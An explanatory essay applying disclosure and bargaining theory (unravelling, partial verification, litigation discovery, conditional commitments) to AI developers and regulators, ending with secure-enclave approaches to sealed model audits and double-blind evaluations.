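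*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with a seller and a buyer that is easy to adapt to a developer and a regulator. Let safety again be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the regulator permits a release if it expects safety to be at least 0.75. If every developer revealed its exact score, only the top quarter would get permission. Now suppose every developer above 0.5 proves only that its score is at least 0.5. These models average 0.75, so the regulator permits all of them, including the half it would have refused had it known their exact scores. A developer with a score of 0.95 has no reason to object, since it gets permission anyway.

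An intermediate option can make things stranger. Suppose that the regulator also allows a limited release if it expects safety between 0.5 and 0.75, and that a limited release is worth half as much to the developer as a full one. In the equilibrium that developers like best, the outcomes are:

| Safety score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | No release |
| 0.25 to 0.31 | Full release |
| 0.31 to 0.69 | Limited release |
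| 0.69 to 1 | Full release |

Developers of the weak models in the second row send the same message as developers of the strong models in the last row, and the average score across both groups is 0.75. A developer whose model scores 0.6 gets a worse outcome than one whose model scores 0.28, but proving its score wouldn't help, because 0.6 only qualifies for a limited release. A real developer is unlikely to announce that its score is "either 0.25 to 0.31 or above 0.69", so the example is mainly useful as a warning about how much developers can hide with true statements.

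Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in these games, and Shishkin and colleagues note that it is the best one for the receiver. The outcome depends partly on how the regulator reads vague claims. If it takes "at least 0.5" to mean the average of the values that fit the claim, the claim will persuade it. If it always treats "at least 0.5" as exactly 0.5, developers above 0.75 will prove that they are above 0.75, and the regulator will be right to reject the rest. This is Milgrom's scepticism again, but here the regulator has to adopt it as a policy.

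Many statements in system cards give which side of a threshold a model is on but not how far it is from the threshold. If a developer says only that its model "stayed below our alert level", the model might have been one question below that level or fifty. The omission is only weak evidence that the result was close, because a developer with a comfortable margin may also have had no reason to mention it. A regulator that wants to know the margin will usually have to ask for it, or make the size of the permitted release depend on it.

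### Proving one result and describing another

Even a willing developer can rarely prove everything. It might let the regulator rerun the forty puzzles but offer only a written description of the novice trial. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) reports an experiment on this mixture of verifiable evidence and unverifiable claims, with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. It notes that unravelling doesn't apply when a sender has to leave part of its information unproven.

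In each of 30 rounds, the sender got two cards numbered from 1 to 9. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The sender told the receiver what both cards were, and could lie. The receiver then saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. In one version of the game the sender chose which card the receiver saw, and in the other the receiver chose. The sender earned a point if the receiver accepted, and the receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

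Senders told the truth about good hands at least 85% of the time, but about bad hands only 20% of the time. When they claimed a good hand and could choose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96% of the time. Of the senders who had a bad hand with one strong card (a 7 or better), 79% described the strong card truthfully and inflated the weak one. A developer who did the same in a system card would fully document the test with the best result and write a flattering paragraph about the other. But when senders said a hand was bad, it was bad more than 98% of the time.

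Letting the receiver choose the check made almost no difference to the receiver's score. Receivers earned 0.782 points per round when they chose and 0.767 when the sender did, and the difference is not statistically significant. When they chose, receivers caught more bad hands that had one strong card but accepted more bad hands that had none. The comparison wouldn't change much for a regulator who cared more about wrongly permitting a dangerous model than about delaying a safe one, because receivers accepted about 28% of bad hands in both versions.

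Part of the problem was that receivers chose their checks badly. When the sender claimed a good hand, receivers checked the higher of the two claims only 65% of the time. Burdea and colleagues calculate that a receiver would have earned 0.848 by always checking the higher claim and accepting only if the sender claimed a good hand and the checked card was both as described and at least a 7. The equivalent rule would have earned 0.822 when the sender chose the evidence, so a receiver who chose checks well would have gained slightly from being able to choose.

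If senders knew about these rules, a sender with one strong card would always point to it, and the receiver's expected earnings would fall to about 0.81 under either rule, which is still more than the students made. A regulator in the receiver's position should check the developer's most impressive claim and set a high bar for it, on the assumption that the developer has exaggerated whatever it couldn't prove. This will sometimes be unfair, because a developer with two solid but unremarkable results would fail, just as a good hand with two sixes failed the rule.

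## What happens when the two sides bargain and one of them holds the evidence?

Regulators also negotiate with developers, for example over how widely a company can release a model, which safeguards it must add and how long outside testing should take. In these negotiations, a regulator has strong reason to use a developer's evidence to drive a harder bargain, which the unravelling argument assumed it wouldn't do. A developer with excellent results may therefore gain little by showing them.

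### Why disputes happen at all

Legal proceedings, strikes and wars are expensive, so it is puzzling that two sides with a rough idea of how a fight would end don't agree on that outcome at once. The political scientist James Fearon addressed this puzzle for states in his 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War". The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to governments racing to build advanced AI. By its summary, he argues that rational states fight mainly because they have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent, or because they can't commit to keeping an agreement.

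Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite had already proved a more precise result about private information in 1983. They considered a seller and a potential buyer of a good, each of whom knows only their own valuation. If it is uncertain which of them values the good more, no voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values it more.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) shows that, to make honesty the best choice for both sides, a bargaining procedure has to reward each of them with the whole gain from the trade. The trade produces that gain only once, so paying it out twice leaves a deficit. Charging both sides a fee to take part wouldn't cover the deficit, because the fee would have to be low enough for people who expect to gain little to accept it.

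If both valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, even the best possible procedure loses 16% of the potential gains. In one such procedure, both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the good at 0.4 asks for 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 bids 0.48. They don't trade because each held out for a better deal, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5. They can work out from the two prices that they missed a worthwhile trade, but the procedure only works if they can't negotiate again.

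Ausubel and colleagues list several limits to the theorem. It assumes that the two valuations are independent and that both sides are risk-neutral, and it covers uncertainty about the good's value but not about how much the other side loses from delay. The loss also shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market. Having more participants doesn't much help a developer that wants to release a model in a particular country, because it usually can't choose its regulator.

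### A worked example

These economists were writing about trade, so any application to AI regulators goes beyond what they showed.

Suppose a regulator has restricted the release of a model and the developer contests the restriction. Lifting it entirely would be worth 1 to the developer and be a loss of 1 for the regulator, and the two can settle by lifting part of it. If they don't settle, they go to formal proceedings, which cost each side 0.1. The developer knows how its trial with novices went, but the regulator doesn't. If the trial went well, the developer has a strong case and wins the proceedings with probability 0.8. If it went badly, the developer has a weak case and wins with probability 0.3.

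After costs, a developer expects 0.7 from proceedings if its case is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. The regulator expects to keep 0.1 against a strong case and 0.6 against a weak one. Both sides know that settling would save them a combined 0.2 in every dispute.

Now let the regulator make one final offer. Only two offers make sense. An offer of 0.7 is just enough for every developer to accept, and leaves the regulator with 0.3. An offer of 0.2 is just enough for developers with weak cases, while those with strong cases refuse it and go to proceedings. If $\pi$ is the probability that the case is strong, the lower offer gives the regulator an average of

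$$(1-\pi)\times 0.8+\pi\times 0.1=0.8-0.7\pi$$

This is more than 0.3 whenever $\pi$ is below 5/7, or about 71%. The regulator therefore makes the low offer unless it is fairly confident the developer is in the right. When it makes that offer, every strong case ends in proceedings.

Suppose half of the cases are strong. The regulator would win 45% of the time if every dispute went to proceedings, but it loses 80% of the disputes that do, because the developers it would usually beat have already settled. An observer who looked only at the proceedings might wrongly conclude that the regulator pursues mostly weak cases.

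A cleverer procedure wouldn't solve this problem. To settle every dispute, the regulator would have to give every developer 0.7, because those with weak cases would claim to have strong ones, and it would keep only 0.3. If it took every developer to proceedings, it would keep $0.6-0.5\pi$ on average, which is more than 0.3 if fewer than 60% of cases are strong. Below that level, the regulator would refuse to take part in any procedure that always led to a settlement. Between 60% and 71%, it would prefer such a settlement to universal proceedings, but it does better still by making the low offer and hoping the case is weak.

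### Who gains from the evidence?

Suppose the developer can now show the regulator its trial, and the regulator can check it. A regulator that knows the case is strong will offer 0.7, since proceedings would leave the regulator with only 0.1. Settling saves 0.2, but the regulator keeps all of it, and the developer gets the same 0.7 it expected from proceedings. If disclosure has any downside for the developer, it is better off staying silent and fighting.

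Suppose instead that the two sides split the saving equally once the facts are known. A developer with a strong case gets 0.8 by disclosing. If it stays silent, the regulator assumes its case is weak, so the developer refuses the poor settlement on offer and gets 0.7 from proceedings. The developer therefore discloses if doing so costs less than 0.1.

The developer might instead be the one to make the final offer. With a strong case it could demand 0.9, leaving the regulator 0.1, which is what the regulator expects from proceedings. If developers show no evidence, one with a weak case could make the same demand, so the regulator has to refuse often enough to deter bluffing. An honest developer with a weak case can get 0.4. A bluff would earn it 0.9 if the regulator accepted and 0.2 if it refused, so the regulator can accept the higher demand at most 2/7 of the time. A developer that has a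 strong case but shows no evidence then averages about 0.76, compared with 0.9 if it can prove its case.

| Bargaining rule | Strong case, silent | Strong case, evidence shown | Highest cost worth paying to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator makes the final offer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Equal split of the saving | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Developer makes the final demand | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

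The evidence and the regulator's ability to check it are the same in every row. Whether the developer produces the evidence depends only on bargaining power.

When the regulator makes the final offer, both sides can end up worse off. Suppose disclosing the evidence would cost the developer 0.03 and save the two sides 0.2 in proceedings. The developer still withholds it. The regulator could promise in advance to give 0.75 to any developer that proves a strong case, which would leave the regulator with 0.25 instead of 0.1. But once it has seen the evidence, it does better by breaking the promise and offering 0.7, and a developer that expects this won't disclose. This is a smaller-scale version of the commitment problem that Fearon described.

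### Lawsuits with and without compulsory disclosure

*Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (Shavell 1989) seems at first to reach a more optimistic conclusion about the same sort of bargaining. It studies lawsuits in which only the plaintiff knows how much it would win at trial. The plaintiff can show its evidence or stay silent. The defendant then makes a single offer, and the plaintiff accepts it or goes to trial. Plaintiffs with claims above a threshold disclose them and settle for more than plaintiffs below it, who stay silent and settle too. If every plaintiff is able to disclose, no case goes to trial.

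Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, gives an example with losses between $10,000 and $50,000, where a trial costs the plaintiff $3,000 and the defendant $5,000. If every plaintiff with a loss of up to $30,000 stayed silent and the defendant offered them $18,000, a plaintiff who had lost $30,000 would rather prove it and collect $27,000, so the silent group would shrink. Now suppose only plaintiffs with losses of up to $15,000 stay silent and the defendant offers $12,000. A plaintiff who had lost $15,000 would also get $12,000 by disclosing, so unravelling stops there. The defendant doesn't cut its offer, because it would lose more on the few plaintiffs who then went to trial than it would save on the rest. If losses are spread evenly, this holds as long as the silent group's losses span no more than $8,000, the two sides' combined trial costs.

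Shavell's result depends on the assumption that disclosure is free. The plaintiff with the $30,000 loss collects $27,000 by disclosing, but would also be left with $27,000 after costs at trial. It is in the same position as the developer with a strong case in the first row of the table. Such a plaintiff loses nothing by disclosing if disclosure is free, but even a small cost would lead it to stay silent and go to trial.

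Sobel (1989), in *An Analysis of Discovery Rules*, models a dispute in which disclosure is costly and both sides have private information. The plaintiff knows how badly it was hurt, and the defendant knows how careless it was. The defendant makes an offer, and if the plaintiff rejects it, the plaintiff makes a final demand. Sobel finds that the defendant never discloses voluntarily, because the plaintiff makes the final demand and so captures whatever disclosure would save.

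Sobel adds that scepticism doesn't help, because even if the plaintiff treats silence as proof of carelessness, a careful defendant can reject the demand and do just as well at trial. The sceptical regulator in the unravelling argument had more power because the developer couldn't escape the regulator's low opinion. An unfavourable inference from silence does less harm to a developer that can take its case to a court or tribunal. If that appeal process is sound, a regulator can't rely on suspicion to get the evidence disclosed during negotiation.

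Sobel also examined compulsory discovery, a rule that forces the defendant to reveal what it knows if the plaintiff rejects its first offer. Discovery makes trials less likely, benefits plaintiffs and harms defendants. In the worked example, if half of the cases are strong and every developer must disclose, the regulator offers 0.7 or 0.2 depending on the case, and everyone settles. The regulator's average rises from 0.45 to 0.55, while developers get what they got before, minus the cost of disclosing. The two sides together gain only if that cost is below 0.1 on average, because half of the disputes would have settled anyway.

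Compelled disclosure can also give too much power to the side demanding the evidence. In Sobel's model, a defendant facing high disclosure costs will pay extra to settle before discovery begins, so even an uninjured plaintiff may extract money from it. A regulator with little evidence could similarly win concessions by threatening a request that would occupy the developer's engineers for months. As Sobel notes, more settlements are therefore not always a good sign, and the paper offers no measure of whether they are fair.

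Shavell finds that discovery has no effect on settlement when everyone can disclose for free, since the parties settle anyway. Discovery matters when some plaintiffs can't prove what they know before trial, for example because they haven't yet hired an expert. As in Dye's model, plaintiffs whose evidence would weaken their case then stay silent too. The defendant expects this and lowers its offer to all silent plaintiffs, so more of those with real but unprovable losses end up at trial. Discovery exposes the plaintiffs who were withholding evidence, but it can't supply proof for those who don't yet have it.

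Shavell also notes that a litigant may withhold evidence to keep the other side from preparing a rebuttal, so disclosure can hurt the litigant's case even if copying the documents costs nothing.

### When a developer will pay to disclose

The rule that the informed side won't pay to disclose when the other side makes the final offer has at least one exception. Farmer and Pecorino (2017), in *Costly Voluntary Disclosure with Negative Expected Value Suits*, point out that evidence can persuade an opponent to give up entirely. Their defendant discloses if it can show the plaintiff that the lawsuit would cost more than it was likely to bring in, and if disclosure costs the defendant less than a trial.

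In the worked example, the regulator never gives up, because it expects to gain 0.1 even against a strong case. But suppose a developer had a 0.95 probability of winning. The regulator would expect to gain 0.05 from proceedings that cost it 0.1, so it would do better to lift the restriction. The developer would keep the full 1 instead of fighting for an expected 0.85, so showing its evidence would be worth up to 0.15 to it. A regulator with the last word may therefore see overwhelming evidence but not evidence that is merely good. If so, it can't reliably tell from a developer's silence whether the developer's case is good or bad.

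The format of the proceedings also affects disclosure. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must pick one. Farmer and Pecorino (2021), in *Discovery and Disclosure in a Signaling Model of Final-Offer Arbitration*, find that this format weakens the incentive for voluntary disclosure if the parties exchange information before they submit their proposals. Costly discovery, which never takes place in the standard version of their model, may then occur. If the parties exchange information afterwards, the results resemble those for an ordinary trial. A government designing an appeals process for AI developers could therefore change how much evidence it sees by setting the deadline for proposals before or after the exchange of information.

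### Why vague evidence can survive

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains more generally why unravelling fails when the receiver sets the terms. Unravelling requires every silent group to include someone who would gain by disclosing their information. But a buyer who proves to a monopolist exactly how much they would pay can expect to be charged that amount. The buyer would then gain nothing from the purchase, so no buyer has a reason to disclose precisely.

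In a model of bargaining over policy, one side proposes a policy and the other can veto it and keep the status quo. Only the side with the veto knows which policy it would like best, and it can show evidence about that preference. No money changes hands, so the model is closer to regulation than a model of a sale would be.

In an AI version, a regulator might propose a level of safeguards, wanting it to be as high as possible. The developer can refuse, as it might under a voluntary framework, and the level then stays at 0. The developer wants some safeguards because accidents hurt it too. If its ideal level is 4, it will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is. If the developer proves that its ideal is 4, the regulator proposes 8, which leaves the developer no better off than with no agreement.

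Suppose the developer proves only that its ideal is between 3 and 5, with every value in that range equally likely. If the regulator's benefit rises in proportion to the level, its best proposal is 6. Any developer in the range would accept that, and a higher proposal would lose more through refusals than it gained in safeguards. By being vague, a developer with an ideal of 4 ends up 2 away from it instead of 4. A developer with an ideal of 3 gets a proposal of 6 whether it is vague or precise, but every other developer in the range strictly prefers to be vague. The regulator gets an agreement in every case, but on weaker terms than with full information.

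Ali and colleagues prove that a huge range of outcomes is possible in such games. Imagine an outsider who knew the developer's type and could commit in advance to a rule about how much the regulator would learn. Any pair of average payoffs that such an outsider could bring about, from full revelation to complete silence, can also arise (at least approximately) when the developer simply chooses what to disclose. The theorem requires three conditions:

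- The informed side never strictly gains by revealing everything.
- Every message has a worst-case interpretation, meaning a type that nobody who could send the message would want the receiver to mistake them for.
- Small changes in what the receiver believes don't rule out responses close to its original one.

This result makes it hard to predict how much evidence a negotiation will produce. Full disclosure is one equilibrium among many, and which one occurs may depend on custom or on what both sides expect of each other. The theorem can fail with only two types, as in the worked example, because it relies on dividing developers into many small groups. Ali and colleagues show that it holds approximately with a finite number of types if each is rare enough.

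In one of their examples, the buyer has some chance of making the final offer but never gains by revealing its valuation, because the seller would accept the same low price whatever the good was worth to the buyer. In the worked example, proof that the developer has a strong case lowers what the regulator will settle for, because the strength of that case also determines how well the regulator would do in proceedings. Bargaining power therefore encourages disclosure when the evidence changes what the other side will accept. This makes evidence about who would win a dispute more useful to a developer with bargaining power than evidence about how much it could concede. A novice trial mostly provides evidence about who would win. An internal estimate of what extra safeguards would cost shows how much the developer could concede, so the developer has good reason to keep it private even in a balanced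 negotiation.

### When both sides are hiding something

Regulators can also have evidence, such as government laboratory results, incident reports or intelligence about attackers, and they too may be selective about what they reveal. In *Bargaining with Hard Evidence*, Eso and Wallace (2019) study a buyer and a seller who may each come across verifiable evidence about what a good is worth and can conceal it. Each side reveals only the evidence that helps it, which leads to mutual suspicion.

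A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how silence can lead two honest parties to disagree even if they start with the same opinion. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the developer and the regulator each have an even chance of finding proof. The developer would show proof of safety and hide proof of danger, and the regulator would do the reverse. Now suppose neither finds anything. The regulator hears nothing from the developer, suspects it is hiding bad news and lowers the probability of safety from 1/2 to 1/3. The developer hears nothing from the regulator, suspects it is hiding good news and raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. They disagree because neither knows that the other's search also came up empty.

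In Eso and Wallace's model, the seller names a new price in every period. If bargaining has a final date and both sides are patient enough, the seller starts with prices that only a buyer with private proof of a high value would accept, then moves to a price at which the two sides are certain to agree. The delay wastes some of the deal's value. The delay is shorter when the parties are better at finding out what the good is worth and when they have more time to bargain, but longer when they are impatient.

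If this carried over to AI, a tight release deadline would lengthen the stand-off, while better testing on either side would shorten it. In the model, perfectly patient parties with unlimited time never trade unless someone discloses evidence, but few developers are that patient when a competitor is about to release a model. The prediction about testing seems more likely to carry over than the one about deadlines, because it depends less on one side naming a price in each period.

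### Do people behave like this?

Experiments on pretrial bargaining suggest that bargaining power affects disclosure, though less sharply than the theory predicts. In Pecorino and Van Boening's *Costly Voluntary Disclosure in a Signaling Game* (2019), participants played plaintiffs who knew how strong their case was, could pay to disclose it, and then demanded a settlement. This resembles the last row of the table, where the informed side makes the final demand. In theory, all plaintiffs with strong cases should have disclosed and all those with weak cases should have stayed silent, but only 67% and 75% did so, respectively.

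Strong plaintiffs benefited from disclosing. Their dispute rate was 50 percentage points lower when they did, though disclosure may not explain the whole gap, since people who disclose may also make more reasonable demands. Weak plaintiffs who disclosed earned less than those who stayed silent. Pecorino and Van Boening say strong plaintiffs were reluctant to disclose because they couldn't keep all the money a settlement saved, which made disclosure worth less to them than the theory assumed.

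If half of the plaintiffs had been strong, these figures imply that a defendant who treated silence as proof of a weak case would have been wrong roughly 31% of the time.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Costly voluntary disclosure in a screening game* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2015), gave the final offer to the uninformed side, as in the first row of the table. Theory predicted no disclosure, but 42% of plaintiffs with strong cases disclosed. They roughly broke even by doing so, although theory predicted a loss. Pecorino and Van Boening attribute this to fairness, because the people making the offers apparently didn't keep the entire saving for themselves.

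Disclosure was more common when the informed side had the last word (67% against 42%). This fits the worked example, but the figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fairness may also matter less outside the laboratory. A regulator's lawyers negotiate on behalf of the public and might feel obliged to get the best terms they can, and a company's executives have similar duties to its shareholders. But officials and companies often deal with each other for years, so they have a practical reason to be fair.

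### How well does this fit AI regulation?

The models are about plaintiffs, defendants, buyers and sellers, and in several ways they fit a developer and a regulator only loosely.

A regulator may be unable to bargain because the law requires it to approve any model that meets a standard and reject any that doesn't. This can make disclosure more likely, because the regulator can't demand concessions from a developer that has shown its evidence. Suppose the regulator in the worked example has to lift its restriction for any developer that proves a strong case. The developer would then get 1 by disclosing instead of 0.7 from proceedings, so it would disclose even if doing so lowered its payoff by up to 0.3. The disadvantage is that the regulator also can't reward partial evidence with a partial release, so a developer that can't quite meet the standard has little reason to show anything.

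A developer's gain also isn't always an equal loss for the regulator. The regulator may want a safe model released as much as the developer does, and then evidence of safety makes the regulator more generous and largely removes the conflict. The bargaining models apply best when the two sides would still want different things if they agreed on the facts, as in disputes over how much delay to accept for a small reduction in risk.

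The public is a third party to all of these bargains. Sobel deliberately leaves out effects on outsiders, including any value they might get from information revealed during a dispute. In the worked example, proceedings only waste 0.2. In reality, they might put a novice trial on the public record, where other regulators, competitors and customers could learn from it. A quick private settlement saves the two sides money but may keep that information from everyone else.

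Shavell's broader work on litigation shows how far private and public interests in suing can diverge. In one example, accidents cost their victims $1,000 each and suing costs $3,000, so nobody sues. If victims did sue, potential injurers would spend $10 on precautions and cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 1%. The average total cost would fall from $100 to $70, including $5,000 in legal costs for each remaining accident. An underfunded AI regulator could similarly settle a dispute that isn't worth fighting on its own, even though fighting it would make other developers more careful.

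Finally, the worked example has only one dispute, but in practice the dispute recurs with each new model, and repetition can solve the commitment problem. Suppose the regulator promises 0.75 to developers that prove a strong case, and developers never disclose again if it breaks that promise. Breaking it gains the regulator 0.05 today. If half of future cases are strong, it loses an average of 0.075 in every later dispute. The regulator does better to keep its promise as long as it values each dispute at more than 40% of the one before it. With a new frontier model every few months, that condition is fairly easy to meet, although a change of government could bring in officials who don't feel bound by the promise.

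Repeated bargaining can also discourage disclosure. A developer that shows a detailed novice trial for one model will find it harder to explain why it has none for the next, and the regulator may use the old results to judge how much testing the developer can afford. The developer may then count future trials as part of the cost of disclosing the first. In the worked example with an equal split, a trial that costs 0.03 to disclose would be well worth showing once, but not if showing it committed the developer to disclosing three more that brought it no benefit.

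## Can a developer prove a claim without giving away its secrets?

The bargaining examples treat the loss from disclosure as a single number, such as 0.03. For an AI developer, much of that loss comes from what the other side learns besides the claim itself. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which this problem leads to war.

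Two countries dispute a territory. The first proposes a way to divide it, and the second either accepts or fights. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong and where its defences are weak. Inspectors could measure the army's strength, but they would also see where the defences are weak.

This example uses the numbers from the regulator's dispute with the developer. The second country wins a war with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Suppose that in a sneak attack on the army's weak point, the first country gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.3, but if the first country attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.3 itself. With two equally likely places, a blind attack loses 0.05 on average, so the first country doesn't try one. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. A strong country that let the inspectors in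 might settle for 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it expects from war, but it would then lose 0.3 to the attack, so it keeps them out. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, the strong country rejects it, and they fight a war that an inspection could have prevented.

A developer that wants to prove its model can't enable a novice to carry out a cyberattack has a similar problem. The most convincing evidence would be the model with its safeguards off, along with records of how the developer trained and tested it. But anyone who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards, the training records would help competitors, and a full report on the safeguards would describe ways around them. Evaluators also have secrets, because a private test loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in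 *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

A strong country would have much less to fear from inspectors who could measure its army without seeing its weak point. Secure hardware and cryptography offer developers something like this, a way to prove a claim without revealing the secrets behind it. They don't help when the other side can exploit the claim itself. For example, a regulator might see proof that a developer has a strong case and still offer it no more than it would get from proceedings. To prevent this, the developer needs some control over what the regulator does with the evidence.

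### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side commit to a rule that depends on the other side's rule. The second country might commit to admitting the inspectors if the first country is bound to offer 0.8 to a strong army and 0.3 to a weak one, and to leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, it would admit nobody and fight. If the first country adopts the matching rule, the inspectors go in, nobody attacks, and each side gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

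They prove that such rules can support a very wide range of outcomes. An outcome qualifies if some joint plan could produce it and each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and withheld their private information. These include outcomes in which the players waste nothing. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this was impossible for many trades because people could lie about their valuations. Here a player can refuse to disclose but can't fake a disclosure, so players don't need to be rewarded for telling the truth.

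Unravelling is not always enough on its own. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, that the countries in the army example can already disclose everything and still go to war.

Rules of the form "I will if you will" can go round in circles. The 2023 paper avoids this with computer programs that read each other's code and, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, disclose and cooperate whatever the other program does. That makes them slightly exploitable. If $u$ is the largest payoff in the game, the most that a player can expect to gain by cheating is

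$$u\left((1-\varepsilon)^{-2}-1\right)$$

or about 2% of $u$ when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

The theorem relies on very strong assumptions. Each side has to see the other's rule, know that it governs the other's behaviour, and be unable to abandon its own rule later. Both have to start from the same probabilities and settle on one of the many outcomes that the theorem allows. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems are currently transparent enough, or able to commit firmly enough, to meet these conditions. A regulator could partly meet them if a law barred it from sharing what it saw in a confidential test or using that information for other purposes, although a later government could change the law.

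Another problem is that reading a program's code might reveal secrets inside it. One suggestion in the paper is to put copies of both sides' AI agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other but can report only their decisions. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side declined to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

### Letting AI agents negotiate in secret

In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea for inventors and investors. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it. In their basic model, an investor who has seen the invention can take the idea without paying, so the inventor shows nothing.

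Their solution uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected part of a computer. It encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The inventor gives the invention to one AI agent, and the investor gives another agent a maximum budget. Inside the enclave, the first agent shows the second the whole invention, and they bargain over a price. If both accept, the investor gets the invention and the inventor gets the money. If either declines, the enclave deletes the session.

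Suppose the invention is worth 100 with investment and the inventor could earn 40 from it without the investor. The agents split the extra 60 equally, so the investor pays the inventor 70 and keeps 30. Without the enclave, the inventor would have earned 40 and the investor nothing.

Enclaves can be broken, so Stephenson and colleagues also ask how valuable a secret they can protect. They divide the secret among several hardware providers so that $k$ of them would have to collude to read it. If each provider's breach is detected with probability $p$ and being caught costs a provider $C$, the secret is safe up to a value of

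$$\Phi=\frac{k\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)}{(1-p)^k}\,C$$

This formula fits a conspiracy that fails if any member is caught, although an intermediate step in the paper doesn't match it. With a 50% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, one provider can protect a secret worth $10 million, and three can protect one worth $210 million. The weights of a leading AI model may be worth far more than that, in which case, by the paper's analysis, the developer should disclose only part of the secret.

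The agents can also make mistakes, but a budget cap limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. In one example, where the best possible invention is worth 1, the cap raises the error at which the investor stops expecting a profit from 0.4 to 0.6. That analysis assumes errors don't grow with the complexity of the invention, which seems doubtful for something as complicated as an AI model.

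A developer and a regulator could use the same arrangement to agree on the terms of a release. But if the regulator's agent saw evidence of a grave danger and the talks then failed, the regulator would have to let the enclave destroy that evidence, which few public bodies could accept. The two sides could instead program the enclave to report any danger above an agreed level, whether or not they reach a deal. Developers with evidence of such a danger would then refuse to take part, but the regulator could treat their refusal as a warning.

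### Running a sealed test on secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave for a single test without any negotiating agents. The method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the weights from it.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the scoring program.
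2. The enclave starts up and produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. The signing key is built into the hardware. Both sides check the signature and compare the software with what they expected.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can read either of them.
4. The enclave computes a hash of the weights and another of the test. It then runs the test and outputs only the overall score.
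5. It signs a record that ties the two hashes to the score, and publishes the record in a public log.
6. When the model goes into use, another enclave loads it, computes its hash, and stops if the hash doesn't match the record. Users get a signed statement that their answer came from the tested model, which guards against a developer testing one model and deploying another.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (weights). Their enclave ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models, and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but according to its price table, that figure is for the same kind of processor without the enclave. The researchers expected a version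 on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to around five times.

Fitting the model into memory also required compressing it. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed version scored 51.4%, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on a GPU. A developer that wanted to show its model lacked a dangerous skill would benefit from an understated score, so a regulator should insist on testing the version that the public will use.

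More recently, Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an enclave on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a private safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, encrypted the questions and graded the answers. A second run used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. This was a big advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic, which used GPT-2 and a five-row sample of questions.

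The paper puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and not from measurements in the pilot. *EnclaveX* (2026), which ran language models in enclaves on the newer H200 chip, also calls the overhead negligible. If these figures are right, overhead is no longer much of an obstacle for models that fit on one GPU. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

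AVERI still had to take a lot on trust. In the full design, a developer can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. Google's code was too difficult to adapt for the pilot, so nobody could check all of it this way, and AVERI accepted the arrangement anyway. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from source to confirm that it was the published version, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so keeping the evaluator's questions secret depended partly on the company that wasn't supposed to see them.

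Model size is another limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that GPU enclaves don't yet support work spread over several GPUs. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least thirteen H100s just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues list multi-GPU testing as their next milestone, so for now the method works for small models but not for the ones regulators worry about most.

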